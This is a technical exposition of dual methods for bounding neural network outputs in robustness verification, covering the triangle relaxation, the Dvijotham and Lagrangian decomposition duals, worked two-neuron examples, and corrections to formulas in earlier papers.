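# Tight Bounds for Neural Network Verification from Dual Decomposition

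## The verification problem and where a bound loses tightness

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region. The usual example is an image classifier. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make an accurate classifier assign the wrong label, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that an attack algorithm's failure to find such images proves little, because a stronger attack may still succeed.

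Many verifiers get such a proof from a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest value the output can take in the region. If the bound is above the property's threshold, the property holds. If it is below, the result is inconclusive, since the true minimum may still be above the threshold. Tighter (larger) bounds therefore prove more properties, but they usually take longer to compute. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to compute tight bounds quickly. The method splits the network into layers, gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share, and penalizes any difference between the copies.

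### Stating the problem as a minimisation

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. The value entering a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation, written ẑ, and the value leaving it is z. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(ẑ) = max(0, ẑ).

A ReLU passes a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For a network of n linear layers with ReLUs between them, the verification problem is then

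minimise ẑₙ, subject to

- z₀ ∈ C (the input lies in the region C);
- ẑₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁ for k = 0, …, n−1 (the linear layers, with weights W and biases b);
- zₖ = max(0, ẑₖ) for k = 1, …, n−1 (the activations).

The output ẑₙ is a single number. The region C can be any set over which a linear function is easy to minimise. A box qualifies because the minimum is found by setting each coordinate to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

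Robustness to small image perturbations fits this form after one extra step. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose the network correctly classifies an image as i, and let C contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. For each wrong label j, the problem is to minimise the score of i minus the score of j over C. If the minimum is positive, i scores higher than j on every image in C. The difference is linear in the scores, so subtracting row j of the final weight matrix from row i, and bias j from bias i, builds it into the last layer. A classifier with ten labels gives nine such problems per image.

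The same technique applies to much more than images. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues assume only that the property is a Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). They encode the property as extra layers at the end of the network, then find the sign of the extended network's minimum output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Reluplex* (2017). One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

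### Why exact answers are expensive

Only the ReLUs make the problem nonlinear. Fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves a linear program, which standard solvers handle well, but m ReLUs allow up to 2ᵐ combinations.

A cleverer method might avoid most of these combinations, but probably not in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT into a question about networks. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. Suppose the network's inputs are 0 or 1. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

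1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. A negated variable x enters as 1 − x. The output neuron adds up the clause values, and its total reaches the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. An efficient exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, and nobody knows an algorithm that does so in general.

The proof by Katz and colleagues has an error in the step from 0/1 inputs to inputs anywhere in [0, 1]. To keep x close to 0 or 1, they compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and require the result to lie in [0, ε]. But x = ½ also meets this requirement, because both terms are then zero. The error is easy to fix: the sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals |x − ½|, so requiring it to be ½ forces x to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves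 of the original proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Because of this hardness, verifiers fall into two groups. A complete verifier decides every property correctly but needs exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier handles larger networks and never certifies a false property, but it may fail to certify a true one. Many complete verifiers split the problem into cases and run an incomplete verifier on each, so better bounds help both groups.

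### A two-neuron example

A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and one output y is enough to show how a bound can fail. Subscripts on ẑ and z index neurons here, since there is only one hidden layer.

- Inputs: x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1].
- Pre-activations: ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂.
- Output: y = −ReLU(ẑ₁) − ReLU(ẑ₂).
- Property to prove: y is always above −2.5.

Finding the true minimum takes four cases. If both neurons are on, y = −(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁, which is at least −2. If only one is on, y is either −(x₁ + x₂) or −(x₁ − x₂), and both are at least −2. If both are off, y = 0. The minimum is therefore −2, which the network reaches at every point of the edge x₁ = 1, such as (1, 0). The property holds by a margin of 0.5.

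Now suppose that going through all the cases would take a verifier too long. Before bounding the output, it computes intermediate bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each pre-activation. In the example, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. No narrower range would be correct, because x₁ + x₂ equals 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (−1, −1), and x₁ − x₂ reaches the same extremes at the other two corners. Both ReLUs are ambiguous, meaning that l < 0 < u, so the bounds do not determine whether the neuron is on or off.

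The simplest way to continue is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges through the network one neuron at a time. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 2], so y is at least −2 − 2 = −4. This bound is valid but does not prove the property. For y to reach −4, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ would both have to equal 2 at the same input. Adding those two equations gives 2x₁ = 4, so x₁ would be 2, which is outside the input region.

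### The triangle relaxation

A better bound keeps the link between each ẑ and its z. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each ambiguous ReLU with three linear inequalities:

- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ ẑ,
- z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

When l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation, which many papers call the PLANET relaxation, allows any point (ẑ, z) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The lower two sides are the ReLU itself, and the third is the straight line joining its endpoints. No approximation is necessary when the intermediate bounds settle the neuron's state, because z = 0 if u ≤ 0 and z = ẑ if l ≥ 0.

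The triangle is the convex hull of a single ReLU's graph between its intermediate bounds, the smallest convex set containing that piece of the graph. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, as part of a general result on activation functions. With the same l and u, no convex relaxation that relates only a neuron's ẑ to its z can be tighter. A relaxation that also uses the individual terms summed in ẑ can be tighter, even if it treats one neuron at a time. If the input set is a box, all the constraints are now linear, so the whole problem becomes a linear program.

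In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality reads z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1. Adding it for the two neurons gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

and hence y ≥ −3. The relaxation allows no better bound, because it admits a point with exactly this value: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, ẑ₁ = ẑ₂ = 1 and z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. The real network at that input has z₁ = z₂ = 1. So the triangle relaxation improves the bound from −4 to −3, and the property, which needs something above −2.5, remains unproved.

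The exact hull of each ReLU still gives the wrong answer for the network because each triangle covers the full range [−2, 2], regardless of which x₁ and x₂ produced a given ẑ. The value 1.5 lies on the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so it is a weighted average of a state where the neuron is off and one where it is fully on. A relaxation that constrains only ẑ and z has to allow this average. But when x₁ = 1, neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged.

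The convex hull of the entire network, taken over all its variables together, would give −2, because a linear objective has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. But finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes, and most methods relax smaller pieces instead, such as individual neurons.

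### Why a dual bound survives early stopping

The triangle relaxation of a large network is a large linear program, and a verifier may have to solve very many of them. It therefore matters whether a solver that stops early still gives a valid bound. A dual method does, because by weak duality the dual objective at any feasible point is a bound on the optimum.

Let v stand for all the variables, f(v) for the output, and g(v) = 0 for the equalities that the method will relax. Let V be a set described by the remaining, simpler constraints. Write p* for the minimum of f(v) over v in V with g(v) = 0. Now choose any vector m of multipliers, one for each relaxed equality, and define

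D(m) = the minimum over v in V of f(v) + mᵀg(v).

The solution v* of the original problem belongs to V and satisfies g(v*) = 0, so the term with the multipliers vanishes there. A minimum over V cannot exceed the value at one of its members, and therefore

D(m) ≤ f(v*) + mᵀg(v*) = f(v*) = p*.

This argument holds even if the problem is not convex or m is a poor choice. Dvijotham and colleagues state it for a maximisation, where the signs flip and every choice of multipliers gives an upper bound.

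A dual solver tries to raise D(m) by changing m. Wherever it stops, the current D(m) is a valid lower bound, though perhaps a poor one, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues both describe their methods as "anytime". To guarantee a valid bound, the solver must solve the inner minimisation over v exactly or use a guaranteed lower bound on it, because a value above the inner minimum could also be above p*. Their methods meet this condition by relaxing constraints so that the inner problem breaks into small pieces with known solutions.

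A primal solver works on v directly, moving between points that satisfy the constraints to lower the objective. If it stops before finishing, its value is above the minimum, so using that value as a lower bound is unsafe. In the example, a primal solver could start at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with z₁ = z₂ = 0, where y = 0. If it stopped there and a verifier treated 0 as a lower bound, the verifier would wrongly conclude that y is always above −1.

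Stopping later does not fix the problem. An intermediate value of −2.2 from the relaxed program is an upper bound on the relaxed minimum of −3, and by itself it guarantees nothing about the network. Bunel and colleagues note that most standard linear-programming relaxations return a valid bound only when solved to optimality. Commercial solvers offer a dual simplex method that gives valid bounds even when stopped early, but each iteration is slow, and the bounds become tight only after considerable computation.

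### Separating the losses

When a verifier returns a bound below the true minimum, the shortfall has two parts:

true minimum − returned bound = relaxation gap + optimality gap.

The relaxation gap is the true minimum minus the best bound that the chosen relaxation allows. In the example, the triangle relaxation has a gap of −2 − (−3) = 1. The optimality gap is that relaxation's best bound minus the bound the solver returned. If a dual solver stops at −3.4, its optimality gap is 0.4 and the total shortfall is 1.4.

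The two need different remedies. More iterations can close the optimality gap, which would be enough to prove that y is always above −3.2. They cannot prove that y is always above −2.5, because even a perfect solver reaches only −3. Switching from a primal to a dual method does not improve this limit. Salman and colleagues considered the dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs unrelaxed and multipliers on each layer's linear and activation equalities. They proved that the best multipliers give exactly the bound of the triangle relaxation. Proving the −2.5 property requires a tighter relaxation or a split into cases.

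Loose intermediate bounds also loosen the final bound, because they widen the relaxation gap. The limits l and u fix the corners of every triangle, so wider limits make larger triangles. Suppose the verifier had only established that both pre-activations lie in [−3, 3], which is true but loose. The upper inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1.5, the sum z₁ + z₂ can reach x₁ + 3, and the best bound drops from −3 to −4. The relaxation gap doubles from 1 to 2, and the bound is no better than the earlier interval bound.

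Limits that every real input already satisfies cannot change the true minimum, but they do tighten the relaxation, as *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) points out for the Lagrangian approach. A loose limit has a sharper effect when it crosses zero. If a neuron's pre-activation is never negative but its computed lower limit is −0.1, the verifier has to treat a ReLU that is always on as ambiguous and relax it to a triangle, when a straight line would have been exact.

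In a deep network these errors accumulate, because the bounds for each layer depend on those for the layers before it. Salman and colleagues list this among the causes of looseness, along with the loss at every ambiguous ReLU and the loss from treating the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently. Good intermediate bounds take a lot of computation, because each neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, and finding each one is a separate bounding problem. Verifiers therefore usually compute them with a fast method and save the slower one for the output.

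Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure these losses in trained networks. They solved the triangle relaxation to optimality, both for the output and for every intermediate bound, and compared the results with those of a one-pass method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018, which sets its multipliers by a fixed rule. They took their reference values from an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

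The measure was robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. A verifier gives an upper bound on this error by counting every image it fails to certify, so a lower percentage in the last two columns means a tighter bound. The networks in the table classify MNIST handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training method | ε | Robust error from the exact solver | Upper bound, triangle relaxation solved fully | Upper bound, one-pass method |
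|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the one-pass bound tight | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To make the one-pass bound tight | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first two rows, the exact solver ran out of time on some images, so the robust error is known only as a range. The fully solved triangle relaxation overstates the robust error of the adversarially trained network by 27 percentage points, even compared with the top of that range. The one-pass method adds another 10 points, which come from both its optimality gap and its looser intermediate bounds. Most of the overstatement for this network comes from the relaxation, so a better solver for the same relaxation can remove only the smaller part.

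The proportions change when the network is trained with the bound taken into account. In the last row, the relaxation adds about 0.3 points to the robust error and the one-pass method adds nearly 7 more, so a better solver and better intermediate bounds could remove almost all of this increase. These are small networks from 2019. Robust error also measures only whether an image passes, not how far its bound fell short.

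## Writing the two dual problems

Building a dual bound requires choosing which equalities receive multipliers and which constraints stay in the inner minimisation. Keeping too many constraints makes the inner problem as hard as the original, while keeping too few gives the solver more multipliers to find. Dvijotham and colleagues put a multiplier on every equality between the layers. Bunel and colleagues keep most of the network's equations in the inner problem and put multipliers only on equalities at the points where they split the network.

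### The Dvijotham dual

For each hidden layer k from 1 to n−1, a vector μₖ prices the violation of the linear equation ẑₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ. A second vector λₖ prices the violation of zₖ = σ(ẑₖ), where σ is the activation function. The last linear layer needs no multiplier, because its formula can simply replace ẑₙ in the objective. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote their dual for a maximisation. For a lower bound it becomes

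d(μ, λ) = minimum of Wₙzₙ₋₁ + bₙ + Σₖ μₖᵀ(ẑₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σₖ λₖᵀ(zₖ − σ(ẑₖ)),

where both sums run over k = 1, …, n−1 and the minimum is over

- z₀ in C,
- ẑₖ between lₖ and uₖ,
- zₖ between σ(lₖ) and σ(uₖ).

The box limits on ẑₖ and zₖ are redundant in the original problem, since every real input satisfies them. Once the equalities have moved into the objective, however, only the boxes limit these variables. Without them, a variable with a nonzero coefficient could grow without limit, and the bound would be −∞ for almost every choice of multipliers. A solver would then have to keep the multipliers inside the small set where this does not happen. The dual that Wong and Kolter derived in 2018 has constraints of this kind. They removed them by a substitution that, as Dvijotham and colleagues point out, makes the problem non-convex. With the boxes, every μ and λ gives a finite bound, so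 the dual is unconstrained.

The next step is to collect the terms that belong to each variable. It helps to define μₙ = −1, so that the output layer has the same form as the others. The minimum then splits into separate parts:

- The input contributes the minimum of −μ₁ᵀW₁z₀ over z₀ in C.
- Each pre-activation contributes the minimum of μẑ − λσ(ẑ) over l ≤ ẑ ≤ u, where μ and λ are that neuron's own entries.
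- Each activation value contributes the minimum of (λ − c)z over σ(l) ≤ z ≤ σ(u), where c is the neuron's entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁.
- The biases contribute the constant −Σₖ μₖᵀbₖ, summed over k = 1, …, n.

A network with thousands of neurons thus gives thousands of problems with one variable each. For an activation value, the sign of λ − c decides the answer: z goes to its lower limit if the sign is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. For the pre-activation of an ambiguous ReLU, the function μẑ − λ·ReLU(ẑ) is a straight line from l to 0 and another from 0 to u. Its minimum must be at l, 0 or u, so it equals

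min{μl, 0, (μ − λ)u}.

If the ReLU is not ambiguous, the function is a single straight line and only the two ends need checking.

In the two-neuron example, the first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second is (−1, −1), and there are no biases. Since μ₂ = −1, c equals 1 for both neurons. With all multipliers at zero, the input and the pre-activations contribute 0, and each activation value contributes the minimum of −z over [0, 2], which is −2. The total is −4, the same bound as from interval arithmetic.

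Now take μ = (½, ½) and λ = (1, 1). The input term is the minimum of −x₁, which is −1. Each pre-activation contributes min{−1, 0, −1} = −1, and the activation values contribute nothing because λ − c = 0. The total is −3, which is the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows.

Each part of d is a minimum of functions that are linear in the multipliers, so d is concave and any local maximum is also a global one. But d links a neuron's ẑ and z only through λ. Inside the minimisation they are separate variables, so ẑ can be at its lower limit while z is at its upper limit, a combination that even the triangle relaxation rules out.

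### Copying the pre-activations

Bunel and colleagues start from the relaxed problem, in which each activation has already been replaced by its convex hull. For an ambiguous ReLU this is the triangle. They sort the constraints into blocks. Block P₀ holds the input region and the first linear layer:

- z₀ ∈ C,
- ẑ₁ = W₁z₀ + b₁.

For k = 1, …, n−1, block Pₖ holds an activation layer and the linear layer after it:

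- lₖ ≤ ẑₖ ≤ uₖ,
- each pair (ẑ, z) in layer k lies in its convex hull,
- ẑₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁.

Neighbouring blocks have only one vector in common. Block Pₖ₋₁ produces ẑₖ, and block Pₖ takes it as input. The method therefore makes two copies, ẑᴬₖ for the block that produces the vector and ẑᴮₖ for the block that uses it, and adds the constraint ẑᴬₖ = ẑᴮₖ. So far nothing has changed except the notation. The decomposition dual then moves these new equalities into the objective, with a multiplier vector ρₖ for each:

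q(ρ) = minimum of ẑᴬₙ + Σₖ ρₖᵀ(ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ),

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, n−1 and the variables satisfy the constraints of their own blocks. Optimisation researchers call this technique Lagrangian decomposition or variable splitting, and Bunel and colleagues credit it to a 1987 paper by Guignard and Kim.

By weak duality, q(ρ) never exceeds the minimum of the relaxed problem, so any ρ gives a valid lower bound.

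No constraint now involves variables from two blocks. With the convention ρₙ = −1, the minimum separates:

q(ρ) = min over P₀ of −ρ₁ᵀẑᴬ₁ + Σₖ min over Pₖ of (ρₖᵀẑᴮₖ − ρₖ₊₁ᵀẑᴬₖ₊₁).

A positive entry in ρₖ adds a penalty when the B copy exceeds the A copy, and a negative entry adds one when the A copy exceeds the B copy. With suitable multipliers, giving the two copies of a pre-activation different values does little to improve the objective. At their best multipliers, q and d both equal the bound of the triangle relaxation. The next section compares them at other multipliers, where they can differ.

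### Why each activation layer goes with the linear layer after it

The blocks could have been drawn differently, but this choice makes each one easy to solve. In block Pₖ, the linear equation gives ẑᴬₖ₊₁ directly from zₖ, so substituting it removes that variable. The objective becomes

ρₖᵀẑᴮₖ − cₖᵀzₖ − ρₖ₊₁ᵀbₖ₊₁, where cₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁.

The weight matrix now appears only in the objective's coefficients. The remaining constraints are the limits and hulls of individual neurons, so the block splits into one two-variable problem per neuron.

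If each block instead held a linear layer followed by its activations, the cut would fall on the activation values zₖ₋₁, and the equation ẑₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ would connect them to the triangles. Every ẑ in the layer would depend on all the entries of zₖ₋₁, so changing one entry to optimize one neuron would affect the others, and the block would in general need a linear-programming solver. A block with two activation layers has the same difficulty. Larger blocks leave fewer equalities to dualize, but each evaluation of the dual takes much more computation.

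For the same reason, only the B copies have box limits. Block Pₖ could validly include lₖ₊₁ ≤ ẑᴬₖ₊₁ ≤ uₖ₊₁ as well, and for a given ρ this could not lower the bound and might raise it. But each of these limits involves a whole row of Wₖ₊₁, so adding them would couple the neurons of layer k again.

Bunel and colleagues chose the blocks with piecewise-linear activations in mind, and they warn that a different activation function might require a different split.

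### Solving the input subproblem

Block P₀ minimises −ρ₁ᵀ(W₁z₀ + b₁) over the input region. With g = W₁ᵀρ₁, which has one entry per input, this objective is −gᵀz₀ plus the constant −ρ₁ᵀb₁, so minimising it is equivalent to maximising gᵀz₀.

If C is a box, each coordinate goes to its upper limit where g is positive and to its lower limit where g is negative. For a box that extends ε in every direction from an image x̄, the minimum is

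−gᵀx̄ − ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

Now let C be an ℓ2 ball, the set of points whose ordinary straight-line distance from x̄ is at most ε. Write z₀ = x̄ + δ, where δ has length at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ is at most the length of g times the length of δ, so it is at most ε‖g‖₂. It equals this value when δ points in the same direction as g and has length ε. If g is not zero, the solution is therefore

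z₀ = x̄ + εg/‖g‖₂, with minimum −gᵀx̄ − ε‖g‖₂.

If g is zero, every point in the ball gives the same value. Dvijotham and colleagues quote the same result for linear classifiers, where the largest value of a linear score over an ℓ2 ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the length of its weight vector.

The 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues instead gives the formula as x̄ + (√ε/‖ρ₁‖₂)ρ₁, with √ε where the radius ε belongs and ρ₁ where W₁ᵀρ₁ belongs. De Palma and colleagues corrected the radius a year later but kept the wrong direction. With that direction, the formula usually cannot be computed, because ρ₁ has one entry per neuron in the first hidden layer while x̄ has one per input.

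When the two sizes match, as in the two-neuron example, the error is harder to notice. For example, on a ball of radius 1 around the origin, where √ε and ε are equal, ρ₁ = (½, ½) gives g = (1, 0), and the minimum of −gᵀz₀ is −1, at (1, 0). The printed formula gives (0.71, 0.71), where −gᵀz₀ is −0.71. This is above the inner minimum, so a verifier that used it could not guarantee its lower bound. The experiments in the 2020 paper are unaffected because they all use boxes.

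The minimum is also simple to compute for some other input regions. Dvijotham and colleagues consider an attacker who may change at most r pixels, each by at most ε. The attacker does best by changing the r pixels where g is largest in absolute value, so the minimum is −gᵀx̄ minus ε times the sum of those r absolute values. The bound is valid even though this region is not convex.

### Solving the ReLU subproblem

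For one ambiguous ReLU in layer k, let ρ be its entry in ρₖ and c its entry in cₖ. The subproblem is to minimise ρẑ − cz over the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A linear function on a triangle always has a minimum at a corner, so comparing three numbers is enough:

min{ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u}.

The first number is the value when the neuron is off with ẑ at its lower limit. The second is the value at the kink, and the third is the value when the neuron is on with ẑ at its upper limit.

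If a ReLU is always off, then z = 0, and the minimum of ρẑ over [l, u] is the smaller of ρl and ρu. If it is always on, then z = ẑ, and the minimum of (ρ − c)ẑ is the smaller of (ρ − c)l and (ρ − c)u. Both cases need the limits l and u stated explicitly because the lines z = 0 and z = ẑ are unbounded. For an ambiguous ReLU, the triangle already keeps ẑ between l and u.

Adding the parts gives the whole dual. If every hidden ReLU is ambiguous,

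q(ρ) = −Σₖ ρₖᵀbₖ + min over z₀ in C of −ρ₁ᵀW₁z₀ + Σ min{ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u},

where the first sum runs over k = 1, …, n and the last over all hidden neurons. No step requires a linear-programming solver.

### The bound in the two-neuron example

The example has one hidden layer, so there is one multiplier vector, ρ = (ρ₁, ρ₂), with subscripts now standing for neurons. As before, c = 1 for both. With l = −2 and u = 2, neuron i contributes

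min{−2ρᵢ, 0, 2(ρᵢ − 1)}.

The input contributes the minimum of −(ρ₁ + ρ₂)x₁ − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)x₂ over the square, which is −|ρ₁ + ρ₂| − |ρ₁ − ρ₂|. If ρ₁ = ρ₂ = t ≥ 0, this minimum is −2t.

| ρ | Input term | Neuron's value at (−2, 0) | At (0, 0) | At (2, 2) | q(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 − 2 − 2 = −4 |
| (¼, ¼) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −3.5 |
| (½, ½) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |

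At ρ = (0, 0), the copies can differ without penalty, so both B copies go to 2 and the bound is the interval bound of −4. As the first section showed, no input in the region makes both pre-activations equal to 2.

Raising the multipliers to ¼ adds a penalty for that mismatch. The best input for block P₀ has x₁ = 1, so the two A copies add up to 2x₁ = 2. The B copies still add up to 4, and the output computed from them is −4. The penalty is ¼ × (4 − 2) = 0.5, so the bound rises to −3.5.

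At ρ = (½, ½), the penalty for the same mismatch is 1, which gives −3, but the corner (−2, 0) is then as good as (2, 2). If ρ rises further, the B copies switch to −2, and the penalty term becomes negative because they are below the A copies. At ρ = (¾, ¾), the input and each neuron contribute −1.5, for a total of −4.5.

No other ρ can give a bound above −3, since q never exceeds the minimum of the triangle relaxation. The tie at ½ also shows which point causes this limit. Averaging (−2, 0) and (2, 2) with weights ¼ and ¾ gives ẑ = 1 and z = 1.5. This point lies inside the triangle but not on the ReLU, and it is the same one the relaxation admitted at the input (1, 0). The copies agree there, so no penalty on disagreement can exclude it.

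### Counting multipliers and operations

Let N be the number of hidden neurons. The Dvijotham dual has 2N multipliers, one in μ and one in λ for each neuron. The decomposition dual has only N, because the link between a neuron's ẑ and z stays inside the block and needs no multiplier. In the example, the two duals have four and two multipliers, respectively.

Most of the arithmetic is in the matrix products. Evaluating q, which gives the bound, takes one product Wₖᵀρₖ for each of the n linear layers, the same operation as sending gradients backwards through the network during training. Improving the multipliers also requires the mismatch ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ. A solver computes the A copies as Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ for the first n−1 layers, as in a forward pass, except that each layer uses the z from its own block. The Dvijotham dual uses the same products, with μ in place of ρ.

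| | Dvijotham dual d(μ, λ) | Decomposition dual q(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | 2N | N |
| Backward matrix products per evaluation | n | n |
| Extra forward products to update the multipliers | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| Work per ambiguous ReLU | Smallest of three values, and one sign test | Smallest of three values |

By this count, q should take no longer to compute than d, but in practice it did. When Bunel and colleagues tuned their solvers to take roughly equal time inside a complete verifier, 160 iterations on the decomposition dual took about as long as 260 on the Dvijotham dual, so each iteration on the decomposition dual took about 1.6 times as long. They attribute the difference to the more complex set over which the inner problem is solved. Since the matrix products are the same, the extra time probably comes from how their program handles the individual neurons.

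Both duals suit graphics processors (GPUs) because the small problems are independent. A program can also handle many bounding problems at once, such as the lower and upper bounds of all the neurons in a layer. Bunel and colleagues report solving several hundred linear programs together on one GPU. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, need no special treatment. Deep-learning libraries have fast routines for the forward and backward products, so the program never has to write out the large, repetitive weight matrix.

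### Sigmoid and other activations

The sigmoid function, σ(ẑ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ẑ)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It has no corners, but its one-neuron problem still has a closed-form solution. In the Dvijotham dual the task is to minimise μẑ − λσ(ẑ) over [l, u]. The minimum is either at an end of the interval or where the slope is zero. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so with s = σ(ẑ) the second case requires

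s(1 − s) = μ/λ, and hence s = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2.

Such points exist only if μ/λ is above 0 and at most ¼. The corresponding pre-activation is ẑ = log(s/(1 − s)), the inverse of the sigmoid. A program evaluates the objective at l, at u and at any of these points between them, and keeps the smallest value.

Dvijotham and colleagues derive the same points, but their final formulas omit the inverse and use s as the pre-activation. For μ = 3/16, λ = 1 and the interval [−2, 2], the correct minimum is about −0.544, at ẑ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Using ẑ = s = 0.75 instead gives about −0.539. The error is small but unsafe, because the computed value is above the inner minimum.

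For the decomposition dual, Bunel and colleagues work out the convex hull of the sigmoid between l and u. If the curve is at least as steep at u as the straight line joining its two ends, that line is the upper edge of the hull. Otherwise, the upper edge is a straight line from the left end to a tangent point t, then the curve from t to u. If l is to the right of where t would be, the upper edge is the curve alone. The lower edge follows by the same reasoning. The tangent point has no simple formula, but a binary search finds it, and the search is needed only during setup. The sign of c then determines whether z lies on the upper or the lower edge, so the program only has to minimise a function of ẑ, piece by piece.

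Evaluating q does not require the convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's hull. The subproblem is therefore equivalent to minimising ρẑ − cσ(ẑ) over [l, u]. This is the one-neuron problem from the Dvijotham dual with ρ in place of μ and c in place of λ, and the same candidate points solve it. The ReLU is a special case, since all three corners of its triangle lie on its graph. For tanh, another S-shaped activation, the interior candidates are ẑ = ±artanh √(1 − ρ/c), which exist only when 0 < ρ/c ≤ 1.

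## Why the decomposition dual is at least as tight for the same multipliers

The two duals give the same bound at their optimal multipliers, but a solver normally stops before it finds them. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for any μ and λ that a solver of the Dvijotham dual reaches, evaluating the decomposition dual q at ρ = μ gives a bound at least as tight as d(μ, λ). An older theorem about integer programming explains where the gain comes from and why, for networks, it disappears at the optimum.

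### The theorem in integer programming

Guignard and Kim (1987), in *Lagrangean decomposition for integer programming*, considered problems with two groups of linear constraints, each manageable without the other. Written as a minimisation, the problem is

minimise fᵀx subject to Ax ≤ a, Bx ≤ b and x ∈ X,

where X requires some or all of the variables to be integers. The usual Lagrangian relaxation moves one group into the objective, with a multiplier v ≥ 0 for each constraint:

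L(v) = minimum of fᵀx + vᵀ(Ax − a) over x in X with Bx ≤ b.

Lagrangian decomposition keeps both groups. It gives one of them its own copy y of the variables and puts multipliers w on the difference between the copies:

D(w) = minimum of fᵀx + wᵀ(x − y) over x in X with Bx ≤ b, and y in X with Ay ≤ a.

The theorem describes the best bound from each method as the minimum of the original objective over a convex set. For the relaxation, this set contains the points that satisfy Ax ≤ a and lie in the convex hull of {x ∈ X : Bx ≤ b}, a result Guignard and Kim take from a lemma that Geoffrion published in 1974. For the decomposition, they show that the set is the intersection of the convex hulls of {x ∈ X : Ax ≤ a} and {x ∈ X : Bx ≤ b}. The hull of {x ∈ X : Ax ≤ a} lies inside the region Ax ≤ a, so the decomposition minimises over the same set or a smaller one, and its best bound is at least as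 high.

A two-variable problem shows the difference. Minimise −x₁ − x₂, where both variables are 0 or 1 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. Both variables cannot be 1, so the minimum is −1. Relaxing the inequality gives

L(v) = −3v + 2·min{0, 2v − 1},

which is highest at v = ½, where it equals −1.5. The hull of the four zero-one points is the whole unit square, and the inequality only cuts off the corner beyond x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The point (¾, ¾) remains, and its value is −1.5.

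The decomposition keeps the inequality together with the zero-one requirement on y. Only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy both, and their convex hull is the triangle where y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Intersecting this triangle with the square leaves it unchanged, so the best bound is −1. The multipliers w = (1, 1) achieve this bound. With these multipliers, the coefficients of x are zero, so x contributes 0, and y contributes the minimum of −y₁ − y₂, which is −1.

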